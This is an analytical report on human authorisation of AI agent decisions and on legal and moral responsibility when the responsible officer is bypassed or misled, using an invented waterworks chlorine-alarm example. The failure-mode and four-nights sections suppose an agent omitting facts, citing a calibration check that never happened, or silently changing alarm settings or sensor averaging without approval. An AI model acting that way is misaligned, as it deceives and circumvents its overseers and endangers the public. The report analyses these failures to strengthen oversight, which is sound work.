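# Human sign-off on AI decisions, and what happens when the responsible officer is bypassed or misinformed

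## What it means for a person to authorise an automated decision

Human authorisation of automated decisions means that a machine proposes an action, which may go ahead only once a person entitled to decide has approved it. Versions of this exist in aviation, power generation, medicine and software operations. The person may be a pilot, controller, doctor or on-call engineer, so this report uses "duty officer" for whoever is on shift with the authority to approve, refuse or stop what a system does. A sign-off is an approval that leaves a record tying a named person to one specified action.

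AI agents have put many more people in the position of authorising automated decisions. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. Many agents pause partway through to ask the user's permission. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that this blurs the line between using a system and overseeing it.

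### An invented example: the chlorine alarm

Suppose a town's waterworks has a single controller on duty at night, and an AI agent reads the instruments and suggests adjustments. An alarm sounds whenever the chlorine reading in the outgoing water rises above a threshold. It has sounded eleven times since midnight, and each time the reading fell back within a minute or two. At 3 a.m. the agent proposes raising the threshold to stop the repeated alarms. The plant's rules require the controller to approve any change to an alarm setting, so a request appears on her screen.

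The proposal might be sensible. If the sensor is failing, the alarm is a nuisance and she will soon learn to ignore it. But if a dosing pump is adding too much chlorine in short bursts, the alarm is correct, and a higher threshold will stop it from sounding while the fault gets worse.

The American and Australian government cybersecurity agencies have published guidance for plants like this one, *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (CISA and ASD's ACSC, 2025). They advise that large language models, the kind of AI behind most current agents, "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for industrial equipment. They suggest that operators put an AI system's recommendations through the plant's existing change process. Under that advice, the agent may suggest a new threshold, but a person has to decide whether to adopt it.

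### In the loop and on the loop

The controller's position is usually called "human in the loop", a phrase with several origins. Thomas Sheridan and colleagues, who worked on remotely operated machines, drew a circuit running from sensors to a controller to motors, which a person could join to monitor or reprogram it. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) think this may be one of the earliest drawings of such a loop. Sheridan and Verplank also devised a ten-level scale of automation for undersea work, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) gives as the origin of the graded levels now familiar from self-driving cars. In aviation, the person in the loop was there to prevent unintended harm, while in the debate over autonomous weapons, their role was to authorise consequential actions. Machine-learning researchers use the phrase for people whose labels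 and corrections train a model. Mitchell and colleagues trace all three roles into today's agents, whose users perform them at once.

Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that "human in the loop" can describe both an annotator labelling training examples and a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring algorithm. They propose to define "in the loop" and "on the loop" by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default and the person can step in to prevent, modify or override it. They compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch. On their account, a mandatory sign-off puts someone in the loop even if signing has become routine.

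The difference between requiring approval and allowing a veto is clearest when the person does nothing. On the scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, while at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto and then proceeds. If the controller is away looking at a pump when the request comes up and doesn't respond in time, the threshold stays where it is at level 5, but at level 6 it goes up without anyone having considered it.

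The answer also depends on the process in question. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could intervene. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route, but can influence emergency braking only by adjusting its sensitivity beforehand.

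A controller is in the loop, in this sense, if the action cannot take effect without her. Authorisation depends instead on a rule that forbids the action without her approval. A waterworks can have this rule but no mechanism to enforce it, for instance if the agent's account on the control system happens to have permission to write alarm settings. The controller then has the authority to approve the change but isn't in the loop.

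Wilson and colleagues would rather drop the "loop" metaphor. When a colleague keeps someone "in the loop", they note, that person receives information and normally need not act, whereas a loop in control engineering carries instructions back to the machine. The phrase therefore lets a vendor give a person information and claim to have given them control. This seems a fair complaint about how people use the words, but it doesn't affect the causal definitions, which depend only on whether the action waits for the person.

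For now, automated actions in industry mostly wait for human approval. The practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is the current default, and many anticipated a move to a human on the loop. One practitioner, speaking of the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start and then gradually taken out of it as confidence in the system grew.

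### Five roles that one phrase runs together

Even with the loops sorted out, "human in the loop" can refer to at least five different things a person might be doing.

The controller is authorising when she handles the threshold request, because the change waits for her to approve or reject it. She is supervising during the rest of the shift if the agent is allowed to trim pump speeds on its own while she watches the readings and can interrupt.

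Someone else reviews the agent's changes afterwards, perhaps a day engineer who reads the night's log at nine. By then the threshold has been up for six hours. The engineer can lower it again and change what the agent may propose tomorrow, but cannot affect what happened in between. This role differs from live supervision because the engineer reviews changes that have already taken effect, however long the delay. If the plant held all of the agent's changes until the engineer had read them, Baum and Laux would class that as live supervision, since the engineer could still stop a change before it took effect.

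*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. From lowest to highest, the user is an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer. An operator plans and does the work, calling on the agent when it is useful. An approver hears from the agent only in specified risky situations that need approval, and an observer can only watch. Feng and colleagues argue that the level of autonomy is a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so a very capable agent can still be required to ask before every action.

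The last role, being answerable, involves no particular action. The answerable person owes an explanation when something goes wrong and bears the consequences. At the waterworks this might be the plant manager, asleep at home. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, use "human-in-command" for a related position, held by the people who keep ultimate authority over a system's objectives. A person can be answerable without having any control. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of oversight structures that make people responsible for preventing harm but give them no real ability to prevent it. Such structures lack what philosophers call meaningful human control, which requires that a system respond to human reasons and that someone who understood it can answer for what it does.

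A large organisation can give these roles to different people, and Gaube and colleagues recommend something similar, with separate layers for real-time intervention, for correcting the system over time and for enforcing rules and contracts. On a night shift, one person tends to hold all the roles, and they can conflict. The controller has to supervise the agent, but she also has to get through the night, and approving the request would stop the noise. Baum and Laux go further and say that someone whose approval the process needs is, in that capacity, part of the process and not yet an overseer of it. To be an overseer, she must also have the preparation and the position to monitor the system and intervene in it. That is stricter than ordinary usage, but it is right in one respect, because a rule that requires her click doesn't by itself give anyone the job of looking for problems.

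### The steps of an authorisation

Pressing the button is one step in a longer sequence. The agent proposes an action. The controller receives an account of it, checks the account and decides. The control system then executes her decision, and the plant keeps a record. The sequence counts as an authorisation only if she has information, competence, time and the power to refuse, which she needs at different steps.

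The *proposal* has to specify an action, such as "Raise the high-chlorine threshold on the outlet sensor to this value until 7 a.m." If the officer instead approves "Resolve the nuisance alarm", she lets the agent choose what to do, and it might disable the alarm altogether.

The *account*, which the agent itself usually writes, supplies the information. A useful one would give the eleven trips, the size of each spike, what the other sensors showed at the time and what the agent doesn't know. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, separates ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer actively questions the evidence and the reasoning. Substantive review requires evidence, some indication of uncertainty and clear criteria. If the screen shows only the new value and two buttons, the controller can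 carry out only a ceremonial review.

*Checking* takes competence and time. The controller has to know that a burst of overdosing and a failing sensor can produce similar traces, and be able to tell them apart. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to validate an AI system's output against alternative sensors, including their own senses. Here she might draw a sample from the outlet and test it by hand. Under Baum and Laux's test, such a check is independent if the person could, in principle, have reached the same judgement without the system. A hand-tested sample would make that possible, but if she has only the agent's summary of the sensor's history, her judgement depends on the agent even when she reads every line. The sample takes perhaps fifteen minutes, however, and she is alone in the control room, so a two-minute limit on her response rules it out in advance.

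To authorise an automated decision, a person needs the power to refuse it, and a formal right to refuse is not always enough. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), collects cases in which people had a formal role but little actual power. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories to decide how much support each would receive. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. When Ofqual, the exams regulator in the UK, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

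EDPS found a different problem in Robodebt, an Australian scheme that issued debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Staff could in theory overrule the notices and understood enough to do so, but management set volume targets, and many staff processed notices without proper review. EDPS therefore lists "fitting intentions" among the conditions for effective oversight, along with information, agency and a means of intervening. The consequences of refusing also have to be bearable for the controller. If the alarm would keep tripping every 15 minutes until morning, with no technician to call, she can refuse in theory but hardly in practice, much like the Polish advisers.

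*Execution* has to match what the controller approved. If she agrees to a new threshold on one sensor and the agent applies it to all four, the other three changes are unauthorised, whatever the log shows. The *record* should hold more than her name and the time. CISA and ASD's ACSC want plants to log AI decisions under an identity distinct from any ordinary user's, so that investigators can trace them. If the agent worked through the controller's login, the log would make the change look like her own idea. The record is also more useful if it preserves what was on her screen.

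### Four ways for the authorisation to fail

Suppose a dosing pump really is at fault, but by morning the threshold has been raised and nobody has looked at the pump. This could have happened in several quite different ways.

In one case, the controller is *not told* a relevant fact. The request describes the eleven trips accurately and contains nothing false, but it omits that the reading from a second sensor, further down the pipe, also rose each time. She reads the request carefully and approves it, but she would have refused had she known about the second sensor.

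In another, she is *told something false*. She reads in the request that the outlet sensor failed its calibration check at 2 a.m., but no check took place. It doesn't matter for her decision whether the agent made this up, copied it from an old maintenance note or received it from a contractor who wanted the alarm silenced. Careful reading may even make things worse, because the false statement answers the question a competent controller would ask, so she needs a source of information that the agent didn't write.

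The account may also be complete and correct, including the second sensor, and she may *approve without judging*. This is her fortieth request of the night, and the previous thirty-nine were fine. One common reason is approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from approving many similar requests. Pressure from above or deference to the machine would have the same effect. In Baum and Laux's terms she is still fully in the loop, since the threshold could not have moved without her, so being in the loop guarantees very little.

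The officer may also never be asked. This is a bypass, in which an action that required her authorisation takes effect without it. The agent may have had write access to the setting. It may have relied on a standing permission that someone gave months ago for "routine alarm tuning". Or it may have left the threshold alone and made the sensor average its readings over ten minutes instead of one. That flattens the spikes and silences the alarm just as well, but nobody had thought to list it among the changes that need approval.

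These cases leave rather similar records, though they look very different from the control room. Whether the controller lacks a fact, believes a false one or doesn't read the request, the log shows her name, a time a little after three, and "approved". Telling the missing fact from the false one would require comparing a copy of what the screen displayed with the plant's sensor data, and even that copy would not show whether she had read it. The bypass leaves no approval, and someone would have to compare the alarm settings with the list of sign-offs to notice that one is missing.

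## Whom the rules hold responsible for an automated system

Suppose the agent at the waterworks had always been able to change the alarm settings, and at 3 a.m. it raised the chlorine threshold on its own. Nobody had told the controller on duty that the agent could do this, and no message appeared on her screen. By breakfast, the town had been drinking over-chlorinated water for hours.

Whether the waterworks controller is responsible depends on which body of law applies. Aviation, shipping and nuclear rules mostly tie responsibility to the post a person holds. The law of war ties it to what a commander knew or should have known, while Britain's law on self-driving vehicles moves much of it from the person in the driving seat to a company. None of these laws covers waterworks, but applying each to the controller helps show how much it matters that nobody told her.

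### Responsibility that comes with the post

Under the American rule for pilots, 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft (*Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations). In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break the flight rules as far as the emergency requires, but must send a written report afterwards if the regulator asks for one. The pilot's responsibility doesn't depend on what the pilot knew. On the rule's wording, a pilot who was never told about an automatic function is as responsible for what it does as a pilot who switched it on.

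The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) also gave airline captains full control and authority "without limitation" over the rest of the crew during flight. The airline's dispatcher, on the ground, must tell the captain about reported airport conditions and faulty navigation aids, but the captain remains responsible even if the dispatcher fails to do so.

Enforcement is somewhat more lenient than the wording suggests. In *Administrator v. Fay and Takacs* (1992), the National Transportation Safety Board, which hears pilots' appeals against penalties, accepted that a captain may sometimes rely on another person's work. This applies only if the task was the other person's responsibility, the captain had neither a duty nor the ability to check the information independently, and there was no reason for doubt. Under this test, the controller would have a decent defence if no screen in the control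 room displayed the current thresholds, but a poor one if she could have called them up. The test is harder to apply to a captain misled by software, because the Board was considering colleagues with their own tasks, and it isn't clear that an autopilot or an AI agent can count as a colleague.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, applies the same idea to ships that may have nobody aboard. Under its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), a human master is responsible for the ship's safe operation "at all times", whatever the mode of operation. The master may work from a remote operations centre ashore, but should be on the ship if anyone else is aboard. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at a time, and each needs enough time to understand the situation before taking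 over. The Code applies to cargo ships and is voluntary for now. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted it in May 2026 with effect from 1 July. IMO plans to adopt a binding version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026).

Unlike the rule for pilots, the Code also covers what the responsible person should receive. Crew and remote operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and take control. The master should receive alerts at all times, and the means of overriding the navigation system should be simple, immediate and independent of that system. An autonomous navigation system that receives a voyage plan should be unable to use or modify it until the master has approved it and verified that it is correct. The system's design, as well as the rule, therefore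 keeps the master in the loop for voyage plans. Collision avoidance on the same ship may be autonomous, with the master only on the loop.

By the Code's standards, the waterworks has failed its controller, since it gave her neither an alert nor an account of the change. She would still be the responsible person, however, because the Code doesn't make the master's responsibility depend on receiving alerts. In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, Leite Neves da Luz calls this danger a "capability gap", in which someone holds operational responsibility without the information, time or authority needed to exercise it. Leite Neves da Luz also points out that the Code leaves civil and criminal liability open, so a misled master is responsible for the ship, but other law determines whether that master must pay damages or face prosecution.

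NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* argues that several of the Code's principles can't be applied in practice, partly because a ship that keeps the human element at the core of its operation might not count as autonomous in the Code's sense. This objection seems overstated, since IMO defines these ships as able to operate independently of people "to a varying degree". But it does identify a real problem, which is that the master's responsibility rests less on the master's own actions as the ship does more without people.

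In American nuclear plants, the corresponding officer is the senior reactor operator, whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses to direct the operators at the controls. A plant must normally keep to the conditions of its licence. Under 10 CFR 50.54(x), it may depart from them in an emergency if immediate action is needed to protect public safety and no adequate action within the conditions is apparent. Paragraph (y) requires a senior operator, "as a minimum", to approve the departure beforehand.

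NRC staff read "as a minimum" in the approval requirement as referring to rank. Under the NRC's draft guidance, *When Licensees Depart from a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), the decision passes to more senior staff if they are available, and they need neither an operator's licence nor the operator's agreement. An industry template had required the emergency director to get a licensed operator's approval as well. The staff replied that plants could require both approvals but didn't have to. A superior can therefore lawfully decide without the one person whose licence attests to knowledge of the reactor, so the approval requirement does not guarantee that the officer on shift will hear of the decision.

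Another paragraph of the same regulation, 10 CFR 50.54(j), treats ignorance differently. According to the eCFR text, anyone who operates equipment, other than the controls, that may affect the reactor's power needs the "knowledge and consent" of the licensed operator at the controls. If the waterworks had such a rule, the controller's ignorance would be evidence that the plant had violated it. An operator who consented to a test because it was falsely described could also argue that they lacked "knowledge" of what was happening. That argument might fail, though, because the paragraph does not define the word.

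Plants licensed under the newer Part 53 follow a looser rule than the older one, which required an operator's consent before anyone worked equipment that affects reactor power. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* retains prior approval for emergency departures, but it lets people work this equipment as long as a licensed operator is monitoring plant conditions. Monitoring is not required during load following, when the reactor adjusts its output to demand on the grid, but either an operator or an automated control system must be able to immediately refuse a demand that could threaten safe operation.

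### Responsibility that depends on what the officer knew

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes military commanders criminally responsible for crimes committed by forces under their effective control if the crimes resulted from their failure to control those forces properly. The commander must have known, or "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known", that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes. The commander must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or have them investigated. The knowledge test is more lenient for civilian superiors, who must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

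If this standard governed the waterworks, the reason the controller didn't find out would matter more than the fact that nobody told her. In 2009, in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, judges of the Court read "should have known" as a duty to inquire, which a commander can breach even if he received no warning. A controller who skipped an hourly check of the alarm settings would risk being held responsible. One who had no idea that the agent could change the settings would have had little reason to inquire, and under the test for civilians she would almost certainly not be held responsible. The Court acquitted Bemba on appeal in 2018, partly because the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulty of commanding troops in another country from a distance. Distance can therefore count in an officer's favour, at least when judges ask what measures were reasonable.

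An officer who received a false report has a different defence. He can argue that his decision should be judged on the situation as it appeared to him at the time. American judges at Nuremberg applied this test in 1948 when they acquitted General Lothar Rendulic on the charge of laying waste to northern Norway without military necessity. He had feared a Soviet pursuit that never came. But under a "should have known" standard, a prosecutor can reply that the commander ought to have obtained a better picture, and it is unsettled how far a commander may trust a machine's report.

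Article 28 also requires a crime committed by a person. An autonomous weapon that strikes a hospital because of a software fault has no intent and so commits no crime. If no human subordinate committed one either, the commander cannot be held responsible under this article, whatever the commander knew.

Ordinary criminal law often requires more than showing that someone "should have known". Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers people whom an AI agent hires to carry out parts of a crime without telling them about the crime. In English law an accessory must intend to assist and must know the facts that make the act criminal, so these helpers' liability probably depends on what they knew. By that reasoning, a controller who approved a request in good faith would not be an accomplice if the request later turned out to be part of someone's plan to poison the town. Krook thinks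 the present rules leave a gap and proposes strict liability for users and hired helpers where the risk is common knowledge, which would make ignorance a weaker excuse.

The United States addresses the commander's position at the weapon's design stage. Directive 3000.09, as issued by the Department of Defense in January 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The required judgement may therefore come entirely before the weapon selects a target, with no human involved when it fires. The directive also requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand and that shows them the system's status. Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon must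 act with appropriate care and follow the law of war. The directive does not specify how much care is appropriate when the status display looks normal but is wrong.

### Responsibility moved to a company

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person in the driving seat of a car that is driving itself is the "user-in-charge", if the government has authorised the car for this. The user-in-charge cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives. If it runs a red light, the "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, answers to the regulator, which can fine it or withdraw the authorisation. Users are still responsible for duties other than driving, such as insurance and seat belts. An injured person claims from the car's insurer under a 2018 act. The government says it aims to have the whole scheme running in the second half of 2027.

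The immunity ends if the car asks the user to take over and the time for doing so runs out. The Act calls this request a transition demand. To be authorised, the car must be able to make the demand noticeable, give the user enough time to take control, and deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. If the same rule applied to the waterworks, it would clear the controller completely, because she never received a demand to take over.

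A misled user is less well protected than one who is told nothing. Suppose the car asks for a takeover because of roadworks ahead, but the real problem is a failing sensor that also feeds the brakes. The user takes over, prepares for roadworks and hits the car in front. The ordinary driving offences apply again from the moment of takeover, and the Act doesn't settle how a court should treat the false explanation. Under the Act, a company commits an offence if it gives the authorities false safety information or withholds information it should have provided, and an aggravated offence if death or serious injury follows. Misleading marketing about a car's ability to drive itself is also an offence. These offences protect the regulator and the buyer, and they cover a false dashboard message only if it can be traced to one of those deceptions.

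Each way of assigning responsibility has a drawback. When responsibility comes with the post, everyone knows in advance who is in charge, and that person has a strong reason to demand information. But it can also fall on someone with no real control, a position Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A test of knowledge is fairer to the uninformed officer, but the lenient version for civilians gives superiors some reason not to look. Moving responsibility to the company places it with the organization that made the design decisions, but only while the machine is formally in control. The moment of handover would be much harder to identify on a night shift than in a car, because the agent and the controller may both be adjusting the plant within the same minute.

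### What the EU AI Act requires of the system and the employer

If the waterworks were in the European Union, the AI Act would probably cover it directly. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of water, and an agent that manages chlorine alarms looks like one. The Act would then place duties on both the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it (here, the plant).

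Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar. The provider must enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it themselves. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

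On the invented facts, both organisations may be in breach. The system rewrites an alarm threshold with no message to the controller, so it is hard to call it effectively overseen. The plant never told her about the agent's write access, so it can hardly have trained her to oversee it. The controller breaches neither article, because neither imposes a duty on the individual overseer. Her employer may still discipline her, and a prosecutor may still charge her under national law. The plant's failure to train her would presumably help her defence against a charge, but national courts would decide how much.

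The Act is also less specific about single decisions than about systems. Even if a provider thoroughly documents an agent's general limitations, the agent can still give the controller a false reason for a particular request. Article 14 gives her a right to proper tools for catching the error, but doesn't guarantee that each account she receives is true. Wilson and colleagues consider the meaning of "human oversight" in Article 14 complex and still legally unclear, which seems to matter in cases like this.

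Under Article 14(5), a deployer using a system that identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. Legislators may waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate, though these are among the uses in which a false match can do the most harm. The two-person check protects better against a careless reviewer than against a misleading system, because two people who look at the same pair of doctored or badly cropped images can make the same mistake.

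The high-risk duties do not bind anyone yet. They were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them shortly before that date. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including water supply and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety legislation, such as machinery.

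### When a person's part is too small to count

Data protection law focuses on the person affected by a decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions, such as those for contracts and explicit consent, come with safeguards such as the right to have a person review the decision. The article's reach therefore depends heavily on how "solely" is interpreted. If any human click were enough to take a decision outside the article, an organisation could avoid it by employing someone to approve the system's decisions without reviewing them.

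European data protection authorities rejected that reading in guidelines of 2018. They wrote that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had scored how likely a person was to repay, and a bank then refused that person a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision, but the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, only the bank would owe the person an explanation, and it could not give one because the agency, not the bank, understood the score.

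The SCHUFA test depends on how much the machine's output influences the decision, not on how diligently a person reviews that output. A loan officer may read every file carefully and still never depart from the score. The judgment doesn't settle how often an officer must disagree before the score stops being decisive, or whether an officer who agrees for good independent reasons draws strongly on the score.

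Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since defined a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Ministers may specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. The test is more flexible than a list of required steps, but organisations must guess where the threshold lies until regulations or court decisions set it.

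All these rules give organisations a reason to involve a human, because enough human involvement removes the special protections. Wilson and colleagues see the same incentive in the AI Liability Directive, a proposed EU law that the Commission has since withdrawn. It would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, and so rewarded companies for saying only that their systems had a human in the loop. Wilson and colleagues expect that most deployed AI systems fall outside the GDPR's protections for the same reason, and that the people affected may learn very little about what the human did.

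These tests don't clearly settle the case of a misled reviewer. Suppose a benefits officer has full authority, good training and twenty minutes for each case, but relies on an AI system's summary of the file. The summary omits a letter in which the claimant corrected her income, and the officer, after considering the case in good faith, refuses the claim. This was meaningful human involvement if judged by the officer's authority and effort, but perhaps not under the 2018 guidelines, because the officer never considered all the relevant data. If a court found the involvement meaningful, the claimant would lose the safeguards for automated decisions, even though the system's omission had decided her case. She could still use the ordinary routes of appeal, but she might not know about the omission.

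## When a supervising officer deserves blame

A court can find the waterworks controller legally responsible and order her to pay damages even if she deserves no moral blame. She deserves moral blame if the townspeople can fairly resent what she did and she ought to feel guilty about it, which can be true even if she broke no law.

People who defend an officer after an accident usually say that she couldn't have known, or that there was nothing she could have done. Set out in full, the defence runs like this:

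1. A person is blameworthy for a harm only if she had enough control over it and knew, or should have known, what was happening.
2. The officer lacked that control, or she neither knew nor should have known.
3. So the officer is not blameworthy for the harm.

The two requirements in the first premise go back at least to Aristotle, who excused people who acted under force or in ignorance. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, apply a version of them to someone overseeing a delivery drone. To deserve blame for a crash, she must have caused or contributed to it, and she must have understood why the drone was crashing and how to prevent it. Control, in this argument, requires slightly more than a causal contribution. An officer who presses "approve" contributes to what follows, but she doesn't control it if the screen offered her no other button.

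The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so anyone who still wants to blame the officer has to reject one of them.

### What accepting the post changes

A ship's captain is held responsible for the ship even while asleep, and many people think this is right. If it is, the first premise looks false, because taking a job can apparently make a person responsible for things she neither controlled nor knew about.

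"Responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished them in 1968 with a story about a sea captain, who was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his job, and responsible for losing the ship because his drinking caused the loss. The first kind of responsibility comes with the post and makes the holder answerable, sometimes to the point of having to resign. Lord Carrington resigned as Britain's foreign secretary in April 1982, days after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, and an official inquiry later declined to blame the government for the invasion. People could think he was right to resign without thinking he was to blame. The first premise is about blame, so the example of the captain does not refute it.

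The post does, however, change what a person should have known. A controller has more reason than a visitor to the control room to learn what the AI agent can alter, because knowing such things is part of the job she accepted. An officer can also be at fault for accepting the post. If she took the night shift knowing that she couldn't read the instruments, her helplessness at 3 a.m. is a poor excuse, because she could have turned the job down. It would be a much better excuse if her manager had told her that the training was sufficient.

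### Ignorance that is the officer's own fault

The second premise depends on the words "should have known". In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith described a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He doesn't know that the treatment is dangerous, but he would have known if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal. Smith called his failure to read it the "benighting act", because it left him in the dark, and the treatment itself the "unwitting wrongful act". She asked whether the doctor deserves blame for the injury or only for neglecting his reading. The answer matters because many doctors neglect their reading and never injure anyone.

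Gideon Rosen took the question further in two papers, from 2003 and 2004. Suppose the controller does harm because she is ignorant of something. Rosen argued that she is to blame for the harm only if she is to blame for the ignorance, and to blame for the ignorance only if it came from an earlier blameworthy failure, such as not asking. But if she didn't ask because she had no idea she needed to, that failure also came from ignorance, and we have to look for a still earlier one. The search can end only at a moment when she knew she was doing wrong and did it anyway. Outsiders can hardly ever be sure that such a moment occurred, so Rosen concluded that we are hardly ever justified in blaming anyone.

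Rosen's view would excuse nearly every officer, including some very careless ones. William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that ignorance can also be culpable when it comes from laziness, arrogance or indifference, provided that we could reasonably have expected the person to do better, even if she didn't notice at the time that she was being lazy. I doubt professional life could go on without something like FitzPatrick's standard. Organisations can in any case make it easier to find the knowing lapse that Rosen requires. If the controller signed a procedure that told her to check the alarm settings every hour, and skipped the check to watch a film, she knew what she was neglecting.

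She could reasonably rely on the plant's approval rule unless something had given her cause to doubt it. So she wasn't necessarily at fault for not asking what the agent could change without her, even though asking at the start of a shift takes only a minute. If she had seen a setting change by itself the week before and said nothing, her ignorance would be partly her own fault.

### One controller on four different nights

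In each version below, the alarm threshold goes up at 3 a.m., a faulty pump keeps adding chlorine, and people in the town fall ill.

On Monday the agent changes the setting itself and no message appears. The controller doesn't know about the change and can't control it, either of which excuses her under the argument, unless she had ignored a warning sign. Boeing put the first pilots of the 737 MAX in a similar position when it left an automatic function out of their manuals. But somebody at the plant gave the agent permission to change alarm settings, and that person may well have had both the knowledge and the control that the controller lacked.

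An AI agent asks a supervising officer for approval and cites a failed calibration check that never took place. She can refuse, but she can't use that power well if she doesn't know the reason is false. Whether she deserves blame for approving the request depends on how easily she could have found out. She was careless if the maintenance log was open on the next screen and showed no check, but if only the agent could read the log, she did what a competent person would have done.

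On Wednesday the agent sends her an accurate report that includes the second sensor, and she approves the change without opening it. The second premise is false in her case, because she had the means to know and the power to refuse, and she chose not to know. She could still be less to blame if the report was so badly written that reading it would have made no difference. She would have neglected her duty, but the neglect wouldn't have caused the illness. Or it might have been the fortieth long report of the night, more than anyone could read between alarms, in which case much of the blame belongs to whoever decided that one person should handle that many.

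On Thursday she reads an accurate request but has only ten seconds to answer it. She can't test a water sample in that time, but she still has some control because she can press "refuse". Refusing leaves the threshold where it was, and the worst result for her is a noisy night. A time limit excuses an officer only to the extent that she had no safe answer. She would have a much better excuse if both answers were dangerous, for instance if the agent had asked whether to cut off the town's water during a fire.

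These verdicts are matters of degree, with no sharp threshold for "enough control" or "should have known." Wednesday's controller would deserve more blame with one report waiting to be read than with forty.

### Harm with nobody to blame

If the controller is excused in the Monday and Tuesday cases, somebody else may be to blame, or nobody may be. In 2004 Andreas Matthias named the second possibility the "responsibility gap". We normally blame an operator for misusing a machine and a manufacturer for building it badly, because each can control and predict what it does. Both judgements are harder to justify when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, because the manufacturer doesn't know what it will learn and the operator can't inspect what it has learned. Matthias thought that society would have to give up such machines or accept that nobody could justly be held responsible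 for some of the harm they do.

Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers could not have foreseen this, and may have warned buyers that the system was unpredictable. The commanding officer didn't order it. The machine can't be punished in a way that would satisfy the victims. Sparrow held that fighting a war justly requires someone to be answerable for each death, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

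Several philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Johannes Himmelreich (2019) argues that a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon can have enough control over the result to be responsible for it, even though the weapon makes choices along the way. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) compare such weapons to other engineered products. A bridge may collapse even though everyone involved met a sensible safety standard, and then it is a mistake to look for someone to blame. The people who set the standard are to blame if it was too low, and a builder who ignored it is to blame for that. Daniel Tigard (2021) treats responsibility as a flexible practice that people can adapt to new technology, as they have before.

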